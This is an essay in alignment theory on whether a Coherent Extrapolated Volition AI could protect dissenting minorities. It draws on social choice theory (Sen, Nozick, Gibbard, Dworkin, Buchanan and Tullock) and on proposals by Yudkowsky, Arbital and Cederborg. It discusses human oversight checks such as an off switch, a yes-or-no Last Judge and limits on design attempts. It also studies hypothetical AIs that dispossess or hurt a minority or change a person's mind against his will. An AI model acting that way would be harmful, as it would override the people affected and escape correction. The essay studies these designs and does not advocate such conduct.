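In the one-way argument, Yudkowsky considers an alternative to CEV in which the AI gives each individual their own wish, which would avoid any tyranny of the majority. He accepts that this might be a good final arrangement but rejects it as a first one, because separate volitions could not rewrite the rules about how they interact. If the programmers drew the boundaries between people badly, the mistake would last forever. Starting collectively is safer, since the collective can still vote for the individual arrangement. He adds that he would start with the individual procedure if it could lead to the collective one but not the reverse.

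The collective procedure can also make decisions that it cannot later reverse. Suppose the 51 use their first vote to shrink the extrapolation base to themselves, and 20 of them later regret it. Those 20 lose the vote to restore the 49 by 31 to 20, but they would have won it by 69 to 31 if the 49 had still been in the base.

Although Yudkowsky might attribute this choice to the extrapolated majority rather than the programmers, it could still result from a programmers' mistake. If the designers had defined "more the people they wished they were" badly, the extrapolated majority might be crueller than it should be, and after the exclusion nobody who suffered from the error could vote to fix it. The one-way argument therefore supports a collective start only if the people who might want to correct the procedure can't be excluded before it is revised.

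Keeping the 49 in the vote takes more than a ban on excluding them, because a majority could also have the AI kill them or alter their minds until they agreed. To keep the choice open, the designers would have to forbid exclusion, killing, and changing people's minds to win their votes. These rules already amount to a short bill of rights, and the justification for them is Yudkowsky's own wish to avoid irreversible steps.

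It would still leave dissenters with little, because it would protect their ability to take part but not what they have. If the 49 could survive without any of the stock, the 51 could choose T without excluding, killing or altering anyone, and could do so again in every later vote.

People who each controlled their own lives and shares could agree to pool them, so the claim that an individual procedure can't become a collective one is also too strong. They couldn't bind anyone who refused, or redraw boundaries that the designers had drawn badly. Adults who dissent may want exactly these limits as protection. The limits are a worse problem for infants, because nothing outside an infant would count unless something in the infant's own volition made it count.

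A designer could avoid some of this by allowing a protection to be removed with the consent of the people it protects. In the example, the protection of the 49 might end if 25 of them voted to end it. The protection would be hard to remove, because people seldom vote away an advantage, and Yudkowsky would probably see it as the kind of inertia he wanted to avoid. But it wouldn't be permanent, and the 51 couldn't abolish it alone.

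### The parallel dispute about constitutions

Legal philosophers have long argued about entrenched rights, which an ordinary majority can't repeal. Waldron opposes them, particularly when judges have the final say on what they mean. He takes rights seriously, but argues that people who do so still disagree about which ones exist and what they require. In his view, entrenching one side's answer denies equal respect to people on the other side by giving their views less weight, whereas a majority vote counts everyone's view equally. Yudkowsky's question to Rovner, about obeying a right he doesn't believe in, draws on a similar idea.

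Henning (2023) makes the idea of an equal say more precise in *Numbers without aggregation*. In his example, a rescuer with one lifeboat can reach either an island with one castaway or an island with two. Henning argues that the castaways should decide, because their lives are at stake, and that each should have an equal vote. If each votes for their own rescue, the boat goes to the island with two.

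He relies on a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

- It gives exactly one verdict (which may be a tie) for every possible set of votes.
- It ignores who cast which vote.
- It treats the two options alike, so that if everyone switched sides, the verdict would switch too.
- If the group is tied or already leans towards an option, one more person moving towards that option settles the matter in its favour.

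An entrenched right breaks the third condition. Suppose repealing a right takes 67 votes out of 100. If 60 people want to repeal it and 40 want to keep it, it stays. If everyone switches sides, it still stays. The rule treats all voters alike but favours keeping the right, which disadvantages those who want it repealed.

Henning says that his argument concerns duties to save people and doesn't extend to actively harming some people to help a greater number. An equal say might justify sending the boat to the larger group, but it would not justify P, in which the AI spends 5 units on hurting the 49. T also differs from the lifeboat case, because the 100 units can be shared and a single rescue can't. Henning also says that if a majority of the castaways vote for a lottery with equal chances, the rescuer should hold it. So a majority may choose to protect a minority, as Yudkowsky hopes extrapolated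 humanity will.

Waldron also assumes that most people are committed to rights, which a CEV designer can't take for granted. His argument counts against Yudkowsky's imagined successor too, because a bill of rights that binds every later procedure, even after people change their minds, would be more firmly entrenched than any national constitution.

Defenders of entrenchment often compare a constitution to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. They argue that a people that entrenches rights is binding itself against moments of panic or hatred. Waldron replies that Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared only a temporary loss of self-control, whereas citizens who dispute a right disagree about what is just, so entrenchment lets one side win permanently.

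The comparison to self-binding fits an AI's designers even less well, because they would be binding everyone else. It fits Yudkowsky's plan better, since extrapolated humanity would decide whether to bind itself. But if the 51 make that decision, they may not restrict themselves in a way that protects the 49.

The stronger case for writing rights in comes from persistent minorities, the groups that always lose. Each of the 49 has an equal vote, but as long as the 51 stay together, the 49's votes never change a result. Equal votes show respect for the 49 as participants but give them no control over what happens to them. Since losing regularly is not in itself an injustice, designers would have reason to entrench protection only against serious harms, such as those in T and P, and to let the majority win on other matters.

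### One person with an off switch

Yudkowsky wanted some check on CEV. He distinguishes between directing the outcome and refusing to take part in it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Until the AI is irrevocably set in motion, the programmers may shut it down, vote on whether to do so, or give that decision to a Last Judge.

The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the AI's prediction and answer yes or no, with no power to ask for changes. Yudkowsky says the theory of safe AI will have to settle whether a judge is necessary at all.

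Arbital explains why a judge who reviews the result of a CEV should answer only yes or no. In its example, ancient Greeks build a CEV and are horrified that the result contains no glorious deaths in battle. They would put the battles back if they could edit the result, but if they refused to look at it, they might miss a technical fault that turns their world into paperclips. A single yes or no lets the judge catch the fault while giving the designers little chance to impose their tastes. The article suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

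A judge would have to tell a moral disaster from an unfamiliar improvement. Yudkowsky thinks any good future would contain something that would horrify people today. He points out that many Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had seen the country in 2000. He also imagines a judge who sees grieving parents whose infants have been taken out of the normal course of human development, and who also sees learned arguments that this was right. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers.

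The judge can only accept or reject the whole future, which is a further problem for dissenters. Suppose an AI would cure every disease and end poverty for 99% of people while persecuting the other 1%. The judge couldn't stop the persecution without also giving up the cures and the end of poverty. Similarly, in the example with 100 units, a judge who rejects T doesn't get the equal division E. Rejecting everything might also leave the world open to a more dangerous AI, and Yudkowsky says that continuing may be better than letting humanity perish.

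The judge thus protects a minority only by noticing what would happen to its members, thinking that wrong, and caring enough to give up everything else. Cederborg also considers making the judge an extrapolated person. This adds another risk, because ordinary designers must define the extrapolation and may do it badly. He argues that a judge could be attached to any goal, good or bad, and might fail with any of them. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he concludes that choosing a safe goal remains urgent, because an AI that achieved some goals would bring about an outcome far worse than extinction.

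### Three attempts

If the judge says no, the programmers may try another definition of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky's candidates include extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people who are all in the top 1% for niceness. But programmers who kept trying until they found a result they liked would be choosing the future themselves.

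He would therefore allow the programmers about three attempts. Choosing one of three options conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, which he treats as the programmers' influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far. After a failed attempt, they should rethink their whole approach before trying again.

Arbital's article gives another reason for a limit. If a team needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably still have flaws that nobody had found. More attempts make it more likely that some definition passes, but they don't make a definition that passes any safer. Suppose that 90 out of 100 possible definitions would lead to the persecution of some minority, and that the judge fails to notice this in one case out of ten. The judge would approve the 10 harmless definitions and 9 of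 the harmful ones, so almost half of the approved definitions would be harmful.

The limit mainly protects humanity from the programmers. It gives dissenters no specific protection, and it could hurt them if the first three definitions all treated them badly but a fourth would not have.

### The contributors' check

Arbital's article later proposed a more elaborate check for a harsher version of the 80% scenario, in which 90% of humanity would still want the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them, and would enjoy that power so much that even a strong minority objection wouldn't outweigh their enjoyment. In the article, the worried minority might include Fred, who funds the project; Grace, who works on it; and Evelyn, who has decided not to oppose it. The procedure would work as follows.

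1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and combines the results as if no check would follow. If any extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes the worry, so that people don't change their wishes in order to pass.
2. The AI extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project and weights them by their contribution. That might mean what they did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did out of what was possible.
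3. The extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on everyone's CEV, with no power to amend it. The AI removes any thought that a later stage might suit them better, because they are supposed to judge only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow.
4. If they vote yes, the AI carries out everyone's CEV. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate others' wishes nor care about their welfare.
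5. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they approve it, the AI carries it out. Otherwise it shuts down safely, and the project either rethinks its plans or follows some course agreed in advance.

The article defends the fallback as poetic justice, since someone who would ignore everybody else if he had the power can't consistently complain when others ignore the part of him that would do so. It defends the final shutdown on the grounds that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

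The check protects the contributors. A reply to the comment about equal weights cites this scheme as a newly added answer, though probably an unsatisfying one. The scheme lets contributors stop everyone's CEV, a power no other minority has. If they decided by a simple weighted majority, a single funder credited with 60% of the contribution could stop it alone.

Other dissenters benefit only if the contributors care about them. Suppose that five of the 100 people built the AI and that all five belong to the 51. T would double their shares, so they would veto it only if they found the treatment of the 49 too horrible to allow. If the five belonged to the 49, they would have a much stronger reason to veto it. Whether the 49 were protected would therefore depend on who had built the AI, even though they would need the same protection in both cases.

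The fallback might help dissenters more directly, since it removes the kind of selfishness that could lead the 51 to T. But it would miss a well-meaning persecutor, such as an inquisitor who cares deeply about heretics' welfare and believes that punishment will save their souls. If that belief survived extrapolation, the filter would not remove his wish to punish them. The filter could also remove harmless people. A hermit who cared about nobody's welfare and wanted only to be left alone would lose that part of his say, even if he would never have used unlimited power against anyone.

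## Can part of each person's life be put beyond the collective choice?

A hermit who wants only to be left alone needs some matters to be his to decide, whatever everyone else wants. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) gives the examples of what colour a person's walls are and whether she sleeps on her back or her belly. A designer could protect dissenters by giving the AI a list of such private matters for each person and letting the combined volition settle the rest. But Sen showed that even a very short list can conflict with the rule that unanimous wishes should be respected, which hardly anyone would reject.

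### The prude, the lewd and the book

Sen's theorem is about procedures that turn individual preferences into a ranking of outcomes for society as a whole. He sets three conditions:

- The procedure works for any preferences people might have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the procedure ranks it higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have a private matter to decide. For each of them, there is at least one pair of outcomes that the procedure ranks as that person does, whatever the others want.

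No procedure can meet all three conditions without sometimes ranking outcomes in a circle, so that no outcome comes out best.

In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd disagree about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier if Prude had to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives their rankings as follows.

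| | Lewd | Prude |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Prude reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Middle | Lewd reads it | Prude reads it |
| Worst | Nobody reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd has the right to decide whether he reads the book. He would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude has the same right over his own reading and would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it", and the three rankings form a cycle.

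The same thing can happen with two unrelated private matters. Suppose Ann may decide between outcomes *a* and *b*, and Ben between *c* and *d*. From best to worst, Ann ranks the outcomes *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and Ben ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Ann's right puts *a* above *b*, and Ben's puts *c* above *d*. Both prefer *b* to *c* and *d* to *a*. The collective ranking therefore runs from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d* and back to *a*.

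An AI with firm instructions to respect both private choices and unanimous wishes could not allow any of the three outcomes in the book example, so its designers would have to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. If private choices come first, Lewd reads the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. If unanimity comes first, the AI must prevent Lewd from reading the book and then choose between nobody reading it, which overrides Lewd's choice, and Prude reading it, which overrides Prude's.

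The theorem matters for protecting dissenters, even though a single dissenter is enough to break unanimity. It forces the designers to say whether people can give up their protection and how the AI should tell that they have.

A rule that protected only choices that don't affect anyone else would leave minorities unprotected whenever anyone objected to what they were doing. Two of Sen's critics, Hillinger and Lapham, argued that liberalism creates no general presumption of freedom when one person's choices affect another's welfare. In a 1971 reply, Sen called this kind of liberalism an "empty box". Someone who hates a book, a dress or an opinion is affected by it, so if the 51 were upset by how the 49 prayed, prayer would no longer count as private.

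### Rights before the ranking

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights limit the outcomes society can choose among, rather than determine how it ranks them. He held that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. Prude and Lewd each decide for themselves whether to read the book. Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, which leaves society nothing to rank.

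Nozick's approach also avoids a cycle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard found, which doesn't depend on unanimity. Suppose Ann wants her walls to match Ben's, while Ben wants his to differ from hers. If both have white walls, Ben would rather paint his pink. Ann would then rather paint hers pink too, Ben would rather go back to white, and Ann would rather follow him. An AI that ranked the four colour schemes by letting each person's preference decide the colour of their own walls would rank every scheme below another. If Ann and Ben each paint their own walls instead, one of them will be disappointed, but nobody will have overridden a private choice.

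The drawback is that people can end up with an outcome that they all like less than another one, as Prude and Lewd do. They might avoid this by making a deal. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who says the two men agree that Prude alone should read the book. The post corrects Cohen slightly, since Prude would read it only if Lewd did not. Such a deal seems to violate nobody's rights, because both men consent to it. But each would be tempted to cheat, Prude by skipping the book and Lewd by reading it in secret, so someone would have to monitor what they read in private. An AI might do this easily, but people who value their privacy may not want it to.

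Nozick treats rights as side constraints, or limits on what an agent may do, rather than as goals to promote. An AI bound by such constraints could not violate one person's rights even to stop other people from violating the same rights of five others. The constraints would prevent the AI from persecuting dissenters, but not from neglecting them.

His approach also requires settling what belongs to whom before anyone chooses. In the example with 100 units, a right over one's own body and mind would rule out P, in which the AI hurts the 49, but it would leave both E and T, and the 51 would choose T. Adding a right to one unit each would leave only E, but then the designers would already have divided the stock. Nozick thinks people's claims to property depend on how they acquired it, so he would reject any division by a central authority.

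### Rights that people can lose by using them

Gibbard proposed a different solution in 1974, which keeps the ranking but makes rights alienable, meaning that people can give them up. Under his rule, a person's right lapses if, once they used it, other people's rights or unanimous preferences would lead to an outcome they like no better than the one they were trying to avoid.

Gibbard's example is about a marriage. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who is willing to marry her. Edwin would most like both of them to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If he refuses her, she will marry the judge, so his right to refuse lapses and he marries Angelina. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, tells the same story with different names to show that without this rule Angelina marries the judge, although she and Edwin would both rather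 have married each other. The rule also resolves the case of the book. If Prude refuses to read it, Lewd will, which is worse for Prude, so Prude's right lapses and he reads it.

Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, identifies two problems. One is that a person's rights depend on which options are available, including options that nobody chooses. If the judge left town, Edwin would regain his right to stay single, although nothing about Edwin or Angelina had changed. Whoever decides which options the AI considers would therefore have some control over people's rights.

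The rule also rewards lying. Suppose Angelina would rather stay single than marry the judge. Edwin's right then stands, and both stay single. But if she pretends to prefer marrying the judge, Edwin's right lapses and she gets to marry Edwin. He could bluff in turn by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. Unless one of them backs down, Angelina marries the judge, which is the outcome both like least. Karni doubts that a result based on threats and cheating can count as just.

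An AI that could read people's minds might prevent the bluffing, but people can be pressured into giving up a right even when everyone's preferences are sincere. Suppose a woman belongs to an unpopular sect, and her employer would dismiss her if she practised her religion. She would most like to practise and keep her job, but she would rather stop practising than be unemployed. If the employer has a right to dismiss her, her right to practise lapses under Gibbard's rule, and the AI can treat her conformity as her own choice. Rights lapse more often when the majority has more ways to penalise people for using them.

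A designer could instead require a person's actual consent before treating a right as given up. The woman could then refuse to conform and accept the consequences. But the AI could produce the outcome that Prude and Lewd both prefer only if they both agreed to it, and people sometimes refuse deals that would benefit them.

### Leaving some wishes out of the calculation

The paradox arises because Prude and Lewd each care so much about what the other reads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several authors avoid it by assuming that people are tolerant or not "meddlesome". The designers of a CEV can't assume that extrapolated people will be tolerant, but they could have the AI ignore some of people's preferences. If it ignored all external preferences in Sen's example, it would count only Lewd's wish to read the book and Prude's wish not to. Lewd would read it and the circle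 would disappear, although both men would still prefer that Prude read it.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against counting external preferences because doing so gives some people more than their fair share of influence. Suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty residents want to swim and 45 want to see plays. The other 15 would use neither, but they admire athletes, so they vote for the pool. The pool wins by 55 to 45, although more people would use the theatre. In effect, some swimmers' wishes count twice because other people approve of them. Similarly, contempt can make an unpopular person's wishes count for less.

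Dworkin didn't expect governments to separate the two kinds of preference, because a ballot doesn't show why someone voted as they did. He instead proposed rights that take decisions away from the majority when external preferences would probably determine them. An AI that extrapolates volitions from people's minds might be able to separate the preferences directly.

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude fewer preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he argued that utilitarians should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards others, and saw no reason why goodwill towards a sadist should extend to helping him hurt people. The sadist's other wishes would still count. Arbital's fallback procedure similarly discards the parts of people that would disregard everyone else.

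In *Laundering preferences* (1986), the political philosopher Robert Goodin complains that a theory based only on utility doesn't distinguish between feeding a starving person and indulging that person's sadism. One of his remedies is to ignore preferences that people would disown. This avoids imposing an outsider's morality on them, but it would add little to CEV. Extrapolation is already supposed to remove such wishes, as it does with Fred's wish to kill Steve, so people would stand by most of the wishes that remain.

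### What the exclusions do to the 49

The effect of the exclusions on the 100 units depends on why the 51 vote as they do. They might be greedy and care only about their own shares. They might be cruel and willing to give up a tenth of a unit each to make the 49 suffer. Or they might be caring and prefer equal shares because they don't want the 49 to go without. The table shows which option wins a majority vote in each case.

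| The 51 are | All preferences count | No external preferences count | No antisocial preferences count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | T | T | T |
| Cruel | P | T | T |
| Caring | E | T | E |

Both exclusions stop P, because without a desire to see the 49 suffer, the 51 have no reason to spend 5 units on it. But the 49 still get nothing, because the exclusions don't remove greed, and the 51 are still better off under T than under E.

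The most troubling result is in the bottom row, where the 51 are caring and all 100 people prefer E. Ignoring external preferences is meant to protect minorities, but an AI that followed this rule would disregard the compassion of the 51, see that each of them would personally get more under T, and dispossess the 49 against everyone's wishes.

The exclusions work much better if the AI adds up utilities. With square-root utilities, T could beat E only if the majority got extra satisfaction from dispossessing the rest. If the AI ignores external preferences, that satisfaction no longer counts, and E wins whatever the size of the minority, as long as everyone gets the same utility from the same share. But if some people got less utility than others from the same resources, perhaps because of an illness, the AI would give them less than an equal share.

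Harsanyi's narrower rule protects dissenters less securely, because people can want to dispossess others without malice. If 99 people sincerely believe that a lone dissenter deserves nothing, their satisfaction at seeing justice done may not count as antisocial. The AI would have to distinguish envy from a sense of justice, and envious people often describe their envy as a sense of justice.

### Good wishes about other people

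An AI that ignored external preferences would disregard parents' wishes for their children as well as compassion. If an infant's own volition were too simple to want a normal upbringing, none of the preferences the AI still counted would favor giving the infant one.

Animals would do even worse, since they matter to the AI only if people care about them. If preferences about others didn't count, even 99 opponents of cruelty to animals could not outweigh one person who enjoyed it, unless the cruelty affected the opponents' own lives. Dworkin's definition covers only preferences about what other people have or do, so a designer could exclude those and still count preferences about animals, but she would then be making an exception because she approved of the wish to protect them.

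Religious duties are harder to sort. A believer may think she has a duty to feed the hungry, to raise her children in the faith and to stop her neighbours from blaspheming. All three concern what happens to other people. A designer who wanted to count only the first would have to judge the content of her religion, which is what Yudkowsky hoped to avoid. Harsanyi's test of whether she bears anyone ill will doesn't settle the matter, because she may want to silence her neighbours for their own good.

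Ignoring external preferences could also break up the communities that a minority protection rule is supposed to protect. The members of a small sect may want, above all, to follow its rules together. Each member's wish that the others follow the rules is an external preference, so the AI would count only her wishes about her own conduct.

Some hostile wishes would get through anyway, because they are about a person's own life. Dworkin considers a white law student who wants white classmates. This preference is about his own surroundings, but he has it only because of his attitude towards black people, so Dworkin calls it parasitic on an external preference. If each of the 51 wanted to live in a neighbourhood without any of the 49, an AI that looked only at whose life the wish concerned might help them drive the 49 out. To exclude such wishes, the AI would have to trace where each preference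 came from, and that might also exclude many ordinary tastes in friends and neighbours.

### Dave's knuckles

Another approach would keep everyone's wishes in the calculation but give each person special influence over the AI's goals for her. Cederborg proposes this in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, arguing from the perspective of Steve, an ordinary person with no special role in the AI project. A clever AI that aimed to hurt Steve would be good at getting around restrictions on its behaviour, so Steve should care most about the AI's goals for him. This holds even if Steve is unselfish, because the AI could hurt him by attacking whatever he cared about.

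Cederborg therefore argues that each person needs meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He calls this feature Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI) and considers it necessary for safety but not sufficient.

He also argues that a Group AI, his term for an AI that simply does what a group wants, can't have this feature. His example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes it. Everyone else wants Dave to stop being that kind of person, and the AI could change his mind without any side effects.

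Cederborg adds assumptions so that the AI has nothing else to consider. Everyone feels equally strongly about the matter, and they agree about everything else, including how to divide resources. Nobody thinks changing Dave would violate his rights, and nobody has a view about individual autonomy or whether the group should get its way. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that the group's will is to stop his knuckle cracking.

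An AI that does what this group wants must change Dave, but one that gives Dave meaningful influence must leave him alone, because the only reason to change him is that others want him to be different. No AI can do both, so no Group AI has the SPADI feature.

Dave's case is not Sen's paradox. Dave objects to the change, so there is no unanimous wish for it, and only one person's private life is at stake. An AI could rank "Dave stays as he is" above "the AI changes Dave" without contradicting itself, though it would be going against almost everyone.

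Sen's paradox would appear if Dave had a neighbour, Carl, who hummed, and each man disliked the other's habit more than he valued his own. Each would choose to keep his habit whatever the other did, but both men would rather lose the two habits than keep them. Their rights over their own characters would then conflict with their unanimous wish. Cederborg's proposal could handle this if Dave and Carl could use their influence to agree to a joint change.

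### Is it still the group's AI?

Suppose the designers built an AI that followed the combined volition in everything except certain private matters, and that it left Dave alone because his character was one of these. Cederborg does not object to giving everyone such influence over their own private matters. But by his definition the AI would not be a Group AI, since it would not always do what the group wanted, so his argument would not count against it. To that extent, whether a group AI with rights escapes his argument depends on what we call a Group AI.

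But if the AI protects Dave because extrapolated humanity values autonomy, it is still doing what the group wants, and Dave is safe only as long as the group feels that way. If the designers built in the protection instead, it holds even when everyone else opposes it. The two AIs could therefore treat Dave identically until public opinion changed. Cederborg similarly points out that if people wanted nothing but cheesecake, an AI that followed their wishes would act just like one designed to make as much cheesecake as possible, even though the two designs are different.

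Someone who favours an unrestricted CEV could reply that Dave's situation is very unlikely. Among billions of real people, many value autonomy, and some would defend Dave for fear that others might object to their own habits next. The example shows only that nothing in the design prevents a CEV from changing Dave, however unlikely that may be. Rovner had the same complaint about the selfish 80%. How much this lack of protection matters depends on how confident the designers are that tolerance would survive extrapolation. Sen suggested that individual liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for collective choice than on people respecting each other's choices.

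Building in the protection also raises the problem Yudkowsky pointed out to Rovner, that the designers have to decide what belongs to Dave. Knuckle cracking is an easy case. If Dave enjoyed frightening his children, his character would be just as much his own, but the children would have a claim too.

### What counts as meaningful influence?

Cederborg doesn't define "meaningful influence", and he accepts that it will sometimes be unclear whether a design provides it. Giving Dave a fixed number of extra votes on his own character would not be enough, because a large enough group could still outvote him. In a group of 100 people who feel equally strongly, his vote would have to count for more than the other 99 combined, and in a group of eight billion, for more than almost eight billion. In Dave's case, meaningful influence therefore has to be the power to decide.

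The AI would also need to know whether the present Dave or an extrapolated Dave decides. The present Dave might refuse a change he would later be grateful for, such as losing an addiction. An extrapolated Dave would be better informed, but if the AI extrapolated him alongside billions of people who disliked his habit, he might come to share their opinion. The group would then have changed his mind through the extrapolation instead of having the AI do it afterwards.

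Dave could have the power to decide what kind of person he is without being free to do whatever he likes. If he enjoyed setting fire to houses, the AI could stop him without making him enjoy it less. It would be acting on a preference about houses and the people in them. Cederborg allows for something like this by stipulating that changing Dave serves no further purpose. When a change would serve one, however, the AI could present almost any interference as a side effect of pursuing another goal. For example, changing Dave might be a quicker way to prevent fires.

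How much the proposal can do for the 49 when the AI divides resources depends on the same difficulty. Under P, the AI has a preference that the 49 suffer, which is clearly about them, so each of them could refuse it. Under T, it may prefer only that each of the 51 have 1.96 units. That preference doesn't mention the 49, who get nothing because nothing is left. If people can refuse only preferences that are specifically about them, the proposal blocks P but allows T. If they can also refuse preferences that merely affect what they get, it blocks T as well. But every division of a fixed stock affects what everyone gets, so any one of the 100 people could then block E too.

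## Would a veto or bargaining power protect dissenters?

If each of the 100 people could block any division that affected her share, each could veto almost everything the AI might do with resources, including T and E.

### What a veto costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock weigh two costs a person faces when a group decides for its members. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of any bargains that people fail to make. Both depend on how many members must agree before the group can act.

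External costs are highest when any single member can act for everyone. In one of the book's examples, a town repairs a street whenever any resident asks, and pays for it with a tax on everyone's property. Residents order too many repairs because their neighbours pay most of the bill. External costs fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision that would harm her.

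Decision costs move in the opposite direction. A group that needs only some of its members to agree can replace anyone who asks for too much. It can't do this when everyone must agree, so each voter has what *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, calls "a monopoly of an essential resource", namely her consent. Suppose the AI could add 100 units to the stock if all 100 people agreed on how to divide them. If each person insisted on 2 units, the demands would total 200 and nobody would get any of the extra units.

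A rational person would choose the rule with the lowest total cost, which usually requires less than unanimity. The chapter makes an exception for decisions that could take away people's rights or property. A person could lose so much from these that she would insist on near-unanimity, however slow the bargaining. T is such a decision, and so is P, the option in which the AI also hurts the 49.

An AI that could read minds and calculate quickly would save people much of the time and effort of bargaining, but it would not overcome stubbornness. The savings seem to favour a veto, since another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that a rational person would always choose unanimity if decision costs were negligible. But if someone with a veto would sincerely rather have everyone gain nothing than accept less than 2 units herself, the AI could only confirm her preference, and she could still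 block any smaller offer.

The argument also depends on people choosing the rule before they know which side of future decisions they will be on, but the 51 already know. By accepting a veto, each of them would give up the 0.96 of a unit they could gain from T, so the designers would probably have to impose it on them.

Unanimity still allows changes that hurt some people, provided that the winners compensate them. In an example from *The Structure of the Models*, a later chapter, 51 people value a measure at $100 each, and 49 people would each need $100 to accept it. The supporters gain $5,100 in total, so they can pay the opponents $4,900 and keep $200. Under T, the 51 would gain a total of 49 units and the 49 would lose the same amount, so full compensation would return everyone to the equal division, E. A veto would therefore stop the majority from simply taking what the minority has.

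### It depends where people start

The veto protects the 49 in this way only if E is the baseline, the outcome when people don't agree. If the 51 already hold everything, each of them can veto a return to E.

A related rule would allow only Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off by each person's own preferences. The table shows which options would satisfy this rule or keep the status quo if the 51 are greedy but not cruel.

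| Baseline | Options that leave nobody worse off |
|---|---|
| E: everyone has 1 unit | E |
| T: the 51 have everything | T |
| P: the 51 have everything and the AI hurts the 49 | P, T |
| Nobody has any of the stock | Nobody having any, E, T |

If nobody starts with anything, T counts as a Pareto improvement because the 49 have nothing to lose. An actual veto would protect them better, since they could refuse T until the 51 offered them a share. But anyone else could also refuse, including a person who wanted half the stock for himself.

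According to the foreword to *The Calculus of Consent*, some early reviewers complained that emphasizing unanimity would preserve the status quo. The foreword calls this shortsighted because the book inspired much research on alternatives to ordinary majority rule, but the book's influence doesn't answer the complaint about the rule. If the baseline for CEV were the world without the AI, rich people could veto any loss of their present wealth, while poor people could use their vetoes only to keep the little they had.

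A superintelligent AI might create so much wealth that it could make everyone better off without taking anything from anybody. A reader commenting on Arbital's article accepts that this could satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but adds that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. Their wishes can conflict however much wealth there is.

### Could one person block everything?

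Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that there are no Pareto improvements when billions of people are involved, because anything a powerful AI did, including nothing, would make things worse for someone. An AI that could choose only Pareto improvements would therefore have no options.

In related discussions he describes Gregg and Jeff, who both regard any benefit to a heretic as a loss. They disagree about who the heretics are, but everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so helping anyone counts as a loss for Gregg or Jeff.

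Strong dislike alone wouldn't have this effect. One reader replied with an example in which an AI can make 20 cakes for one fanatic and nine heretics. The fanatic loses as much when a heretic gets a cake as he gains from getting one himself. If he receives 11 cakes and each heretic receives one, he gains 2 overall (11 − 9) and each heretic gains 1.

Everyone gains in this example, but the fanatic gets more than half the cakes because he resents other people having any. An equal division would have given him two. More fanatics would leave the heretics with less, because each fanatic would need at least as many cakes as all the heretics together. With three fanatics and seven heretics, the heretics could share at most five cakes.

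Cederborg's argument therefore depends on someone whom no number of cakes would satisfy. His example is Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Dave, a heretic, objects to being punished. An AI would make Dave worse off by punishing him and Bob worse off by sparing him.

The reader doubted that Bob's view would survive extrapolation. Heretics already go unpunished, so sparing them would not be a change for the worse. Heresy might also mean nothing to people who knew the true nature of the universe. And since Bob tolerates ordinary trade that benefits heretics, it was unclear why he should object to an AI that also benefits them.

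Cederborg answered that Bob objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, which Bob considers worse than heretics going unpunished. Many people think that someone with power, such as an armed police officer who encounters a shooting, can have a duty to act. Extrapolation might change some people like Bob, but the problem would remain if even one of them kept his view. Changing them all might mean rewriting their morality in ways they would find horrific.

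The reader eventually accepted that the argument works when the baseline has no superintelligence. He then proposed a baseline in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that an AI Bob considers unethical would exist either way. Cederborg replied with a second fanatic, who agrees with Bob about everything except that he doesn't consider an AI a person if it never acts. This fanatic thinks the idle AI is harmless and only an AI that acts without punishing heretics is a disaster. The reader found the second fanatic less convincing than Bob.

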